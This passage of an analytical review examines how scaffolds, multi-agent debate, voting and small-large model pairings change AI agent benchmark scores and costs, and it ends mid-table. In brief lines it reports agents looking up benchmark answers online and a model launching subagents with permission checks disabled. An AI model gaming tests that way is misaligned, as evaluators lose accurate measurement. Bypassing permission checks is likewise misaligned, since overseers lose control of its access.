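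In the leaderboard's best-known result, accuracy at higher reasoning effort was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons and rose in the other 15. The paper's summary describes this as a reduction in most runs, but the 21 include cases where accuracy was unchanged. Several of the benchmarks had 50 tasks or fewer, and the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens. The result is better evidence that a modest amount of extra reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy in these scaffolds than that it reduced accuracy.

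The logs also contained failures that had little to do with the models. On three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed. One customer-service scaffold included examples from the benchmark itself in its prompt, and the team discarded that scaffold's results. Some agents also looked up benchmark answers online.

### Cost, and how much the scaffold explains

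Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used the leaderboard's data in *Just a Wrapper?* to compare scaffolds on cost as well as accuracy. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving would equal two years of progress.

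The figure of 100 is the top of the range and comes from charts of the best accuracy reached at each cost in each scaffold, so the cheap and expensive results may come from different models. Changing the scaffold for a single model had less consistent effects. On GAIA, a specialised research scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate, but made others more expensive, less accurate or both. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, the specialised scaffold lowered cost and raised accuracy for every model.

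Gundlach and colleagues also used a regression to ask whether models or scaffolds explain more of the differences between scores. They began by predicting the log-odds of each score from the benchmark and the price of the run:

$$\text{log-odds}(\text{score}) = a + b\,\ln(\text{price}) + \text{benchmark effect}$$

The initial regression explained 52% of the variance, after adjustment for the number of variables. Adding an effect for each scaffold improved the prediction more than separately adding an effect for each model.

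The regression can't show how much scaffolds matter in general. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so it's hard to separate a good scaffold from an easy set of tasks. Starting with the benchmark effects reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Both the model and the scaffold affect what a run costs, so holding price constant removes part of the effect of each. The result also depends on the sample, since adding one very poor scaffold would make scaffolds look more important. The researchers note that many of their comparisons are relative to a single general-purpose scaffold, and that the data can't show how scaffolds have changed over time.

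Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed individual task results from the same leaderboard with a different statistical model. They found about a 50% probability that models vary more than scaffolds do, so their data favour neither, but an 84% probability that scaffolds have more effect than models on which tasks an agent solves. Agents with different scaffolds can therefore have similar scores while solving different tasks.

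### Why rankings can look both stable and unstable

Changing the scaffold can change how models rank as well as their scores, because some models gain more than others. Gundlach and colleagues found that the ranking stayed roughly the same on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On GAIA, however, only about 58% of pairs of models kept the same order in both scaffolds, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, models that ranked higher in one scaffold tended to rank lower in Claude Code, although this result probably depends on a handful of Claude models.

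*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks ranks agents in the same order as the full benchmark, which would save money by running fewer tasks. In the test that involved new scaffolds, Ndzomga chose the subset using some scaffolds and then checked it on agents that used another. Using data from the same leaderboard and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, Ndzomga reported that rankings stay stable when scaffolds change, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, even though scores become harder to predict. This seems to be the opposite of the previous finding, but the study compared the subset's rankings with the full benchmark's.

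Each "agent" in that ranking is a model together with its scaffold. Suppose model X beats model Y in one scaffold and loses to it in another. A good subset of tasks would reproduce both results, so Ndzomga's method would count the ranking as stable, while Gundlach and colleagues would count a reversal. The two findings are compatible because Ndzomga tests the effect of using fewer tasks, and Gundlach and colleagues test the effect of changing the scaffold. Ndzomga's correlations are high partly because the full score includes the subset's tasks.

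Hardy and colleagues measured both kinds of stability on the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 means a perfectly reliable ranking. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of models alone, meant to hold for other scaffolds too, scored between 0.15 and 0.84.

More tasks would not fix this. With an unlimited number of them, Hardy and colleagues' formula for the reliability of a model ranking reduces to

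$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{fit}}/n}$$

Here *V*<sub>model</sub> is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, *V*<sub>fit</sub> is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and *n* is the number of scaffolds tested. If the two variances are equal, testing with one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks there are. Two scaffolds raise it to 0.67 and four to 0.8. For Online Mind2Web, the researchers estimated that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

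They also found that rankings agreed most across scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, where Gundlach and colleagues had found a negative relationship for one pair. Average agreement across all the models and scaffolds can be high even if one small comparison shows the opposite.

### Small average effects on safety benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change scores on questions about bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusing requests. Six models answered directly and in three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. A ReAct loop and a scaffold with a critic each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate model call and combines the answers. It lowered the average by 7.3 points.

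Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce often dropped the answer options when it split the questions. The separate calls then treated the question as open-ended, and a final call had to match their answers to the original options. Even without map-reduce, making the same questions open-ended could move scores by 5 to 20 points. Part of the apparent loss of safety may therefore come from the change in format.

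Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with Starace. GAIA questions require agents to find information and work through several steps, so a scaffold can determine whether they reach the answer. Gringras's questions were short, and the models had no access to outside information. The ReAct agents had a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the question's text, and used a tool in only about a quarter of their answers.

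Averaging over models also hid large effects. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same questions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test of compliance with banking rules. Average compliance across four models stayed between 87% and 92% in all five scaffolds, but one Qwen model ranked first of the four when a reviewer checked its work and last when it had to search for the bank's policy.

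Gringras also reports that scaffolds explained 0.5% of the variance in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The effect of scaffolds isn't necessarily negligible, because shares of variance are usually small when each result is a pass or fail. For example, if two scaffolds are used equally often and succeed 70% and 80% of the time, the variance between them is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the 10-point gap explains only 1.3% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues analysed whole benchmark scores, which average out most of the variation between tasks, so their percentages can't be compared with Gringras's.

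### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

Some of the difference between two scaffolds' scores is due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, but repeating one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything moved its score from 73% to 87%.

Liu and Han tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified in three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), without internet access. Switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning one scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 in every run, whichever scaffold it used. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in 8 of 12 comparisons. Depending on the model, the most expensive scaffold cost anywhere from less than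 10% more than the cheapest to three or four times as much.

No scaffold was best for every model, and a few differences were large. OpenCode's truncated replies hurt Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, over two runs each. Most gaps between scaffolds were smaller than Starace's, perhaps because all three scaffolds are finished products that give the model a working command line. How a scaffold is connected to a benchmark can matter more than its design. Liu and Han cite another comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

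They also calculated that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real gap of about 12 points only half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would detect a real gap of about 5 points four times in five.

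## What other agents add beyond extra computation

In Starace's experiment on GAIA, one model took the roles of planner, actor and rater in turn. A scaffold can also run several complete agents on one task, each with its own context window. Such a team uses far more tokens than a single agent, and extra tokens can raise a score even if the agents never see each other's work. A team's gain can therefore come from extra computation, cooperation between the agents, or both.

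### Votes, debates and orchestrators

In the simplest arrangement, a model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer becomes the final one. The attempts are independent and differ only by chance. In a debate, the agents also answer separately at first, but then they read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds before a final vote. An orchestrator instead divides the work among subagents.

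Voting can raise accuracy without any communication between agents. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is correct 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting strengthens whichever answer the model gives more often. Voting also requires answers that can match. Five different patches for the same bug can't be counted as votes, so a coding system needs a test suite or another model call to choose between them.

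### The compute effect and the coordination effect

Researchers often compare a team with one quick attempt by a single agent. A debate between five agents over two rounds makes ten model calls, so this comparison credits communication with everything that nine extra calls can do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two:

$$p_{\text{team}} - p_{\text{one}} = \underbrace{\left[p_{\text{team}} - f(B)\right]}_{\text{coordination effect}} + \underbrace{\left[f(B) - p_{\text{one}}\right]}_{\text{compute effect}}$$

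Here *p*<sub>team</sub> is the team's accuracy, *p*<sub>one</sub> is the accuracy of one attempt, and *f*(*B*) is the best accuracy that attempts without communication can reach on the team's budget *B*. The equation is true by definition, since *f*(*B*) cancels out. Nobody can measure *f*(*B*) exactly, because that would mean trying every way to use the budget, so researchers have to use a real baseline, such as a vote, instead.

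The paper's example uses results that Choi, Zhu and Li published in 2025 for 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single attempt averaged 67.0%, a vote of five 74.7%, and a debate between five agents 71.5%. Compared with the single attempt, debate seems to add 4.5 points. But the vote alone adds 7.6 points, which leaves a coordination effect of −3.1 points. (Both figures come from unrounded scores.)

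This comparison isolates the effect of debate unusually well, because the vote counted the answers that the debaters gave in the first round, before they had read each other's. Debate used all the computation that the vote did and more, but was less accurate on average. A better use of the budget could only raise *f*(*B*), so the true coordination effect is −3.1 points or lower. But debate lost in only seven of the 14 combinations, winning in six and tying in one. About half of the average loss comes from a small Qwen model on arithmetic, which scored 99.0% by vote and 76.0% by debate. Without that case, the average loss is 1.6 points.

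A baseline that uses less computation than the team can still show that coordination added nothing, if it matches the team's performance. To show that coordination helps, the team has to beat a baseline that used at least as much computation.

### What a debate costs

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of single attempts that use as many tokens as one debate. Each attempt has a prompt of *c* tokens and an answer of *ℓ* tokens. With *K* agents and *T* rounds, a debate makes *KT* calls, and in every round after the first each agent also reads the other *K* − 1 answers. Dividing the total by the cost of one attempt gives

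$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

Suppose the prompt and the answer are each 500 tokens long, so that one attempt costs 1,000 tokens and *r* is 0.5. Five agents make ten calls over two rounds, which costs 10,000 tokens. In the second round, each agent also reads four answers of 500 tokens, which adds another 10,000 tokens across the team. The debate costs 20,000 tokens, as much as 20 single attempts:

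$$k = 5 \times 2 + 1 \times 5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 20$$

At this ratio, a vote among five attempts uses a quarter as much computation as the debate. A third round would raise the debate's total to the equivalent of 35 attempts. Ten agents debating for two rounds would use the equivalent of 65 attempts, because the amount of text the agents read grows roughly with the square of their number.

The formula assumes that answers stay the same length and that agents read only the previous round. It also counts tokens read and tokens written equally, although providers usually charge less for input. If only written tokens counted, the debate in the example would be equivalent to ten attempts. The paper recommends that researchers report six resources: tokens, thinking tokens, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Two systems that match on one of these can differ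 widely on another.

### A debate with the wrong messages

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. In the mixture of agents, five agents each read and rewrote all five first answers, and one more model call combined the results.

| Arrangement | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
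|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1,172 | 40.8% |
| Vote of 16 | 13,982 | 58.1% |
| Mixture of agents | 13,409 | 50.8% |
| Debate, five agents, three rounds | 19,571 | 56.7% |
| Same debate, with messages about other questions | 19,144 | 55.0% |

Debate scored 15.9 points higher than the single attempt. It scored 1.5 points lower than the vote while using 40% more tokens, though the difference in score could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −6.5 to +3.5).

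In the last row, each message an agent received was an answer to a different question, adjusted to the same length. The debate still beat the single attempt by 14.2 points, so nearly all of its apparent benefit remained when the agents had nothing relevant to tell each other. Some of that benefit came from protection against failed replies. About 16% of the single attempts gave no readable answer, which counted as wrong, compared with 4% of the calls in the real debate.

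Debate also made the agents agree on wrong answers. All five ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent attempts. Agreement of this kind makes additional agents less useful. If the correctness of *K* answers has an average pairwise correlation *ρ*, averaging them reduces random variation only as much as a smaller number of independent answers would:

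$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

On this measure, five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.7 independent answers. Stopping the debate after the first round and counting the votes would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a difference well within the range expected from chance.

In theory, these messages should add little, because all the agents saw the same question and nothing they wrote could contain further evidence about the answer. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from reading them. A real model can gain, because reading another attempt is one way to use more computation on the question, but the same tokens could instead go to generating more answers and taking a vote.

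Agents that hold different evidence can gain from exchanging messages. To test this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi wrote puzzles with four candidates to judge on ten criteria. All five agents saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each saw two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. A vote without discussion was correct in 7.7% of the puzzles, and debate raised this to 18.2%. A random guess would be right 25% of the time, and one agent with all ten criteria scored 92.5%. The agents often left out useful evidence, and every agent mentioned everything that only it could contribute in just 6% of the puzzles. A stronger model might share evidence better, but the problem arose from splitting the evidence, so a fair test would also include one agent that can see all of it.

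### Nine studies with better baselines

To see how far these results generalise, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. In 474 comparisons, a team was measured against a vote or a single agent under the same limit. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and scored higher in only 26% of these comparisons. The estimated deficit in log-odds is 0.195 (95% confidence interval 0.067 to 0.323), which would lower a score of 50% to 45%.

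Eight of the studies had baselines of this kind, and the average difference was negative in every one. In the ninth, by Wunderlich and colleagues, debate beat a vote of ten by 1.3 points, and a mixture of agents beat the same vote by 2.7. Those systems used roughly comparable amounts of computation, but the researchers compared them using a chart of cost against accuracy instead of giving them equal budgets on each question.

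Five studies reported results for both a single attempt and a vote. Teams of agents beat the single attempt in 123 of 318 comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat the vote. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the single attempt were large enough to distinguish from chance, so many of the 53 were probably not real improvements.

The results depend on how closely the budgets matched. Teams trailed votes by an average of 5.1 points, but trailed single agents with the same limit on thinking tokens or iterations by only 1.2 points. In Tran and Kiela's study, which matched thinking tokens, teams led single agents by 7.7 points at a limit of 100 tokens, which cut off the reasoning of both. Teams trailed by about 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points at higher limits.

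The SMFR benchmark is an exception, and it shows how easily the effect of tools can be mistaken for a benefit of teamwork. A vote over five GPT-5 answers scored 57.0%, automatically designed teams scored between 20.2% and 63.0%, and a multi-agent system that human experts had designed for the task scored 96.5%. The expert system had specialised tools that the single agent lacked, so its 39.5-point lead over the GPT-5 vote does not measure the benefit of coordination.

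The nine studies are not a random sample. Six are sceptical audits, one supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a systematic search. In a new study, teams are predicted to do anywhere from 0.515 worse to 0.125 better in log-odds, so a team could still win a fair comparison. The audit did not test whether teams benefit from running tools in parallel in separate environments, which some of the largest teams do.

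### From financial research to Minecraft

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested teams on longer tasks that require tools. The study ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 configurations. A *centralized* team has an orchestrator, a *decentralized* team debates, and a *hybrid* team has an orchestrator whose subagents can also exchange messages. An *independent* team joins its members' outputs without a vote. The table gives averages over models, and the last column compares each kind of team with a single agent.

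| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Relative change, worst team to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (an analyst's research) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralized | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralized | −35% to +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralized | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | −19.2% to +1.7% |
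| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The most extreme results were a relative gain of 80.8% (28.2 percentage points) for the best finance team and a relative loss of 70.0% (39.8 percentage points) for the worst PlanCraft team.

The researchers attribute the contrast to how well the work divides. In the financial tasks, one subagent could study regulatory filings while others looked at news or a company's operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent followed these leads one after another and covered fewer of them. Crafting an item in PlanCraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup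 was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

The 70% loss came from the independent team, which had no way to choose between its members' outputs, so it isn't evidence against voting. The budgets were only loosely matched, because Kim and colleagues gave each system the same maximum total number of iterations, but centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents averaged 7.2. The baselines did not include a vote, so part of the 28-point finance gain could come from extra computation. The averages for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are also rough, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, with each task worth 5 points.

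### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a system's score from properties such as the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and the single-agent score on the task. The terms that involve the number of agents decide when additional agents help:

$$\text{effect of more agents} \;\propto\; 0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

*P* is the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at *P* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a score of about 45%. The equation predicts that more agents will help below that score and hurt above it. The researchers report that the full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations not used to fit it, compared with 20% for a random choice.

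The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the other coefficient were exact, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. Some of the experiment's averages also contradict the rule. Decentralized teams gained on Workbench, where a single agent scored 62.9%, and centralized teams lost 6.6 points on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent scored 34.4%.

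Sajjadi Mohammadabadi objects that the single-agent score is confounded with the benchmark and the model family. A low score may occur on a task that divides well, as with Finance Agent, in which case the threshold partly reflects the choice of tasks. High scores also leave less room for percentage-point gains, so gains shrink near the top whether or not coordination hurts performance. To attribute a loss to coordination, researchers need a baseline without communication that used no more computation. A search for a break in the data from the nine studies found none. In Tran and Kiela's experiment, single agents led at 500 or more thinking tokens, whatever their starting accuracy.

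A threshold could still arise in principle if each round of debate corrected a fixed share of wrong answers and corrupted a fixed share of right ones. Once accuracy was high enough, debate would corrupt more answers than it corrected and accuracy would fall, just as tools that fix some answers and spoil others can lower a strong model's score. For the threshold to be 45%, the corrected share would have to be 0.82 times the corrupted share. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose that ratio to reproduce the threshold and presents it as an illustration that isn't based on measurements.

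Checking the threshold by plotting gains against single-agent scores creates a separate problem. A single agent's measured score includes some luck. A lucky run raises the score and lowers the team's apparent gain by the same amount, so the plot slopes downward even if ability has no effect on the gain. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, show that when the luck in the two systems' scores is unrelated, the slope approaches

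$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda)$$

where *β* is the true slope and *λ* is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real ability. If *λ* is 0.8 and the true slope is zero, the plot will have a slope of −0.2. Kim and colleagues' equation predicts scores instead of gains, so this does not apply to it directly, but it does apply to the simplest way of testing their rule.

### A team that serves customers

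Yang and Shi avoided the problem by measuring each model's ability on one set of tasks and the team's gain on another. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, shop or telecom company while following written rules. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an adviser on company policy. All three used the same model as the single-agent system. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six models.

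The team did worse than the model working alone in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company type that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). The 45% rule clearly predicts a gain in two combinations, both in telecom, but the team did worse in both. GPT-5-nano fell from 32.7% alone to 19.3% in the team, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 34.0% to 12.0%.

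Yang and Shi let the single agent run without a token limit but capped the team at four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's output tokens per conversation. Teams typically used about three to six times as many tokens as the single agent, and many ran out before they finished. On telecom, Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.3% alone and 10.7% in a team, where 68% of conversations exhausted the budget. Removing the limit in the three combinations that scored 45% or less brought the team level with the single agent at best, even though the team then used 5.5 times as many tokens.

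A design fault probably explains a good part of the loss. Yang and Shi had required in advance that the database agent carry out at least 90% of the orchestrator's instructions to change records exactly as written, but it did so for only 25%. The orchestrator planned without seeing the definitions of the database tools, and 13% of its instructions named a tool that didn't exist. In a small trial of a corrected version, the agent carried out 13 of 18 instructions as written, but the researchers did not repeat the full experiment. They report results for the original team and label this a departure from their plan.

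The 28-point loss therefore came from one flawed team, and a better one might do much better. The experiment is still a useful warning against adding agents just because a single agent scores below 45%. It can't show whether gains fade as models improve, since the estimated slope was −0.41 with a confidence interval from −1.51 to +0.68, which includes zero. The result also depended on which model played the simulated customer. The only tie between the team and the single agent was with GPT-5-nano on airline tasks, where it scored 42.7% alone, but the team gained 10 points when a different model played the customer.

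### Where several agents do better

Web research provides some of the clearest gains for strong models. In R&D World's table, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on BrowseComp with one agent and 93.3% with several, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% to 88.5%. Both single-agent scores were far above 45%. The stronger model, Mythos 5, also gained more, since using several agents removed 44% of its failures and 27% of Opus 4.8's.

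BrowseComp suits a team because its answers are hard to find but easy to check. Subagents can follow different leads at the same time, and an orchestrator can recognise the right answer when one of them finds it. The table gives no token budgets and no score for a set of separate attempts, so we can't tell how much of the 5.3-point gain for Mythos 5 comes from extra compute and how much from coordination. Several lone agents with a good way to choose between their answers might achieve much of the same gain.

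Anthropic now tests teams of agents separately. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a multi-agent section that includes a team version of ProgramBench, which the card also lists among its long-context tests. To measure coordination with ProgramBench, a tester would have to give the single agent and the team the same budget and tools, and make sure that subagents' permissions matched too. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found very rare cases of the model launching subagents with permission checks disabled, which in a test would give the team access that the tester had not intended.

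The largest teams of agents have worked on mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents translated a proof of the theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Over 11 days, they wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses, using about six billion output tokens.

The first attempts also used several agents, but failed. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the agents lost track of how results depended on each other and duplicated work. The project succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of the theorems and their dependencies. Agents used the map to decide what to prove next, and could search plain-language descriptions of existing results before starting a new one. This is good evidence that the way agents coordinate can determine whether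 a large team succeeds. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the platform also made Lean's checks faster, and about 7% of the final proof's substantive lines came from the failed attempts.

Anthropic reports no single-agent run with the same number of tokens. Such a run would be hard to arrange, because a single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need almost two years to write six billion. A team can finish sooner even if it uses its tokens no more efficiently, and a comparison that matches only tokens would not show that advantage.

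Lean also protected the team from the kind of error that spreads in a debate, because the checker rejects an invalid proof however persuasively an agent argues for it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists reliable outside checks among the conditions under which communication could raise accuracy, but adds that a fair comparison would give the single agent the same checker.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two more cases. An unreleased Claude model coordinated about 60 subagents to prove that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, up from a previous record of about 42%. It generated more than 600 initial ideas and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The agents took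 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

Neither project compared its results with those of a single agent given the same budget. For Navier–Stokes, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours amount to 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one agent about a century. Measuring the effect of coordination would require a smaller problem that a single agent can finish.

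## When a system can call a stronger model

Debates and votes usually combine copies of one model or models of similar ability, but other systems combine models that differ widely in ability and price. *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 at $10, so developers have good reason to save the larger model for work that needs it.

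There are four common arrangements. A small model can do the task itself and ask a larger one for advice, or it can orchestrate by giving parts of the task to larger models. A large model can also orchestrate smaller ones. A router can read each question and pick one model to answer it alone. Each arrangement produces a single score, from which it may be hard to tell how capable any one model is.

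### A small model with a larger adviser

Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a guide for developers, explains how the first arrangement works. The small model runs the task and decides when to call the adviser, much as it would with a search engine. Anthropic's server then sends the larger model the whole record of the task so far, rather than a question written by the small model. The larger model returns a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long. The adviser has no tools, so the small model does all the searching and editing.

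In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% on BrowseComp by itself and 41.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its adviser. The pair cost more than Haiku alone but 85% less than the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 58%, judging by Anthropic's figures. The announcement gives no score for Opus alone, but Tabbit lists 83.7%, probably with different settings. If that is roughly right, advice closed about a third of the gap between Haiku and Opus, perhaps because Haiku still had to find and read the web pages.

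With an adviser, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench with nine programming languages, and cost 11.9% less per task than it did alone. This comparison is less controlled because Sonnet had its reasoning mode on when it worked alone and off when it had an adviser, and only the pair had a special coding prompt. Turning off reasoning could account for some of the saving.

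The benefit also depends on when the small model calls the stronger one. Anthropic found that a reminder to consult the adviser raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet models and slightly lowered the pass rate of Opus models. A stricter prompt raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7.5 points on coding tasks but lowered it by about 4 points on web research. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration* describes an experiment by Lance Martin of Anthropic in which Fable 5's advice at the start helped little because the ideas it ranked highest tended to work worst. Its advice during the task helped more because Sonnet 5 tended to keep pursuing small gains without reconsidering its approach.

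A tester can easily undercount the larger model's work. Anthropic leaves the adviser's tokens out of its usage totals, listing them separately and billing them at the adviser's rate. In a sample response in the guide, the total is 531 output tokens, but the adviser produced another 1,612. The usual output limit doesn't apply to the adviser either, so a test that relies on that limit to enforce its token budget would allow the pair more tokens than the small model had alone.

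### A small model in charge

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to direct larger ones. The Nvidia-led team started with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalised cost and delay. The trained version, Orchestrator-8B, could search the web, run code and call other models, including GPT-5. The table gives scores on the text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The costs are averages per question over that exam and a second set of questions.

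| Model in charge | Search and code only | With other models to call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7%, 1.3 cents | 30.6%, 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B | not reported | 37.1%, 9.2 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8%, 76.2 cents | 34.6%, 52.5 cents |
| GPT-5 | 35.1%, 30.2 cents | 21.2%, 17.8 cents |

The paper reports that an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-5, but GPT-5 was one of the models it could call. Access to the other models raised Qwen3-8B's score by 25.9 points before any special training. Training added 6.5 points and, more importantly, cut the cost by two-thirds. The 2-point lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference between two independent runs would be about 1.4 points even with all 2,500 questions.

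GPT-5 scored 14 points lower when it could call other models. It gave most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model from the same family. In the same role, Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5 instead, and so scored 9 points higher than GPT-5 had.

Su and colleagues also replaced Orchestrator-8B's helpers with a set that included Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. Its score fell from 37.1% to 22.0%, and its average cost rose from 9.2 to 34.8 cents. Its weights had not changed, so a score for this kind of system means little without a list of the models it can call.

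### A large model in charge

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reports results for the reverse arrangement, in which the stronger model delegates to other models, on an internal test of difficult web searches. Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% alone. When it had no search tool and relied on subagents to search, it scored 87.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 subagents, 85.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 subagents and 92.3% with other copies of Opus 4.5.

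The choice of orchestrator mattered more than the choice of subagents. With Sonnet 4.5 subagents, replacing Opus with Sonnet as the orchestrator lowered the score by 18.9 points, from 85.4% to 66.5%. Opus's scores with its best and worst subagents differed by only 6.9 points. The card gives no costs for these runs, and some of the gain over Opus alone may come from extra tokens.

Claude Fast gives Anthropic's costs for a later pair of models. On the full BrowseComp test, Fable 5 alone scored 90.8% at $40.56 per problem. When it directed Sonnet 5 subagents, it scored 86.8% at $18.53, less than half the cost. On an easier subset, Martin found that the pair cost 60% more than Fable 5 alone and did no better.

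The main difference between the two tests was the amount of reading, about 31 million tokens per problem on the full test and 370,000 on the easier one. Each time the models hand over work, the orchestrator writes instructions that the subagent has to read, and the subagent writes a report that the orchestrator has to read. Claude Fast calculates that instructions and a report of 2,000 tokens each cost $0.144 in total. Sonnet 5 reads a million tokens for $2 and Fable 5 for $10, so delegation begins to save money when a subagent reads more than

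$$\frac{\$0.144}{\$10-\$2} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 18{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The easier problems needed about 20 times that much reading, so the cost of one handover can't explain the loss. Subagents may also have read the same pages as each other. An agent working alone can store its earlier text and reread it at a tenth of the normal price, while each new subagent's starting material costs full price or more.

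A developer can also save money by running the large model at a lower effort setting. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored about 53% on Humanity's Last Exam at its lowest effort setting, for $0.30 per question, and 61% at its highest, for $2.23. A smaller model paired with a large one may therefore cost less than the large model at full effort but more than the large model at low effort.

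### Dividing the credit

Suppose a small model solves 40 of 100 tasks alone and a large model solves 70. When the small model can call the large one, it does so on 50 tasks, and together they solve 65. The table shows which claims about the small model these figures support.

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| It solves 40% of the tasks alone. | Yes |
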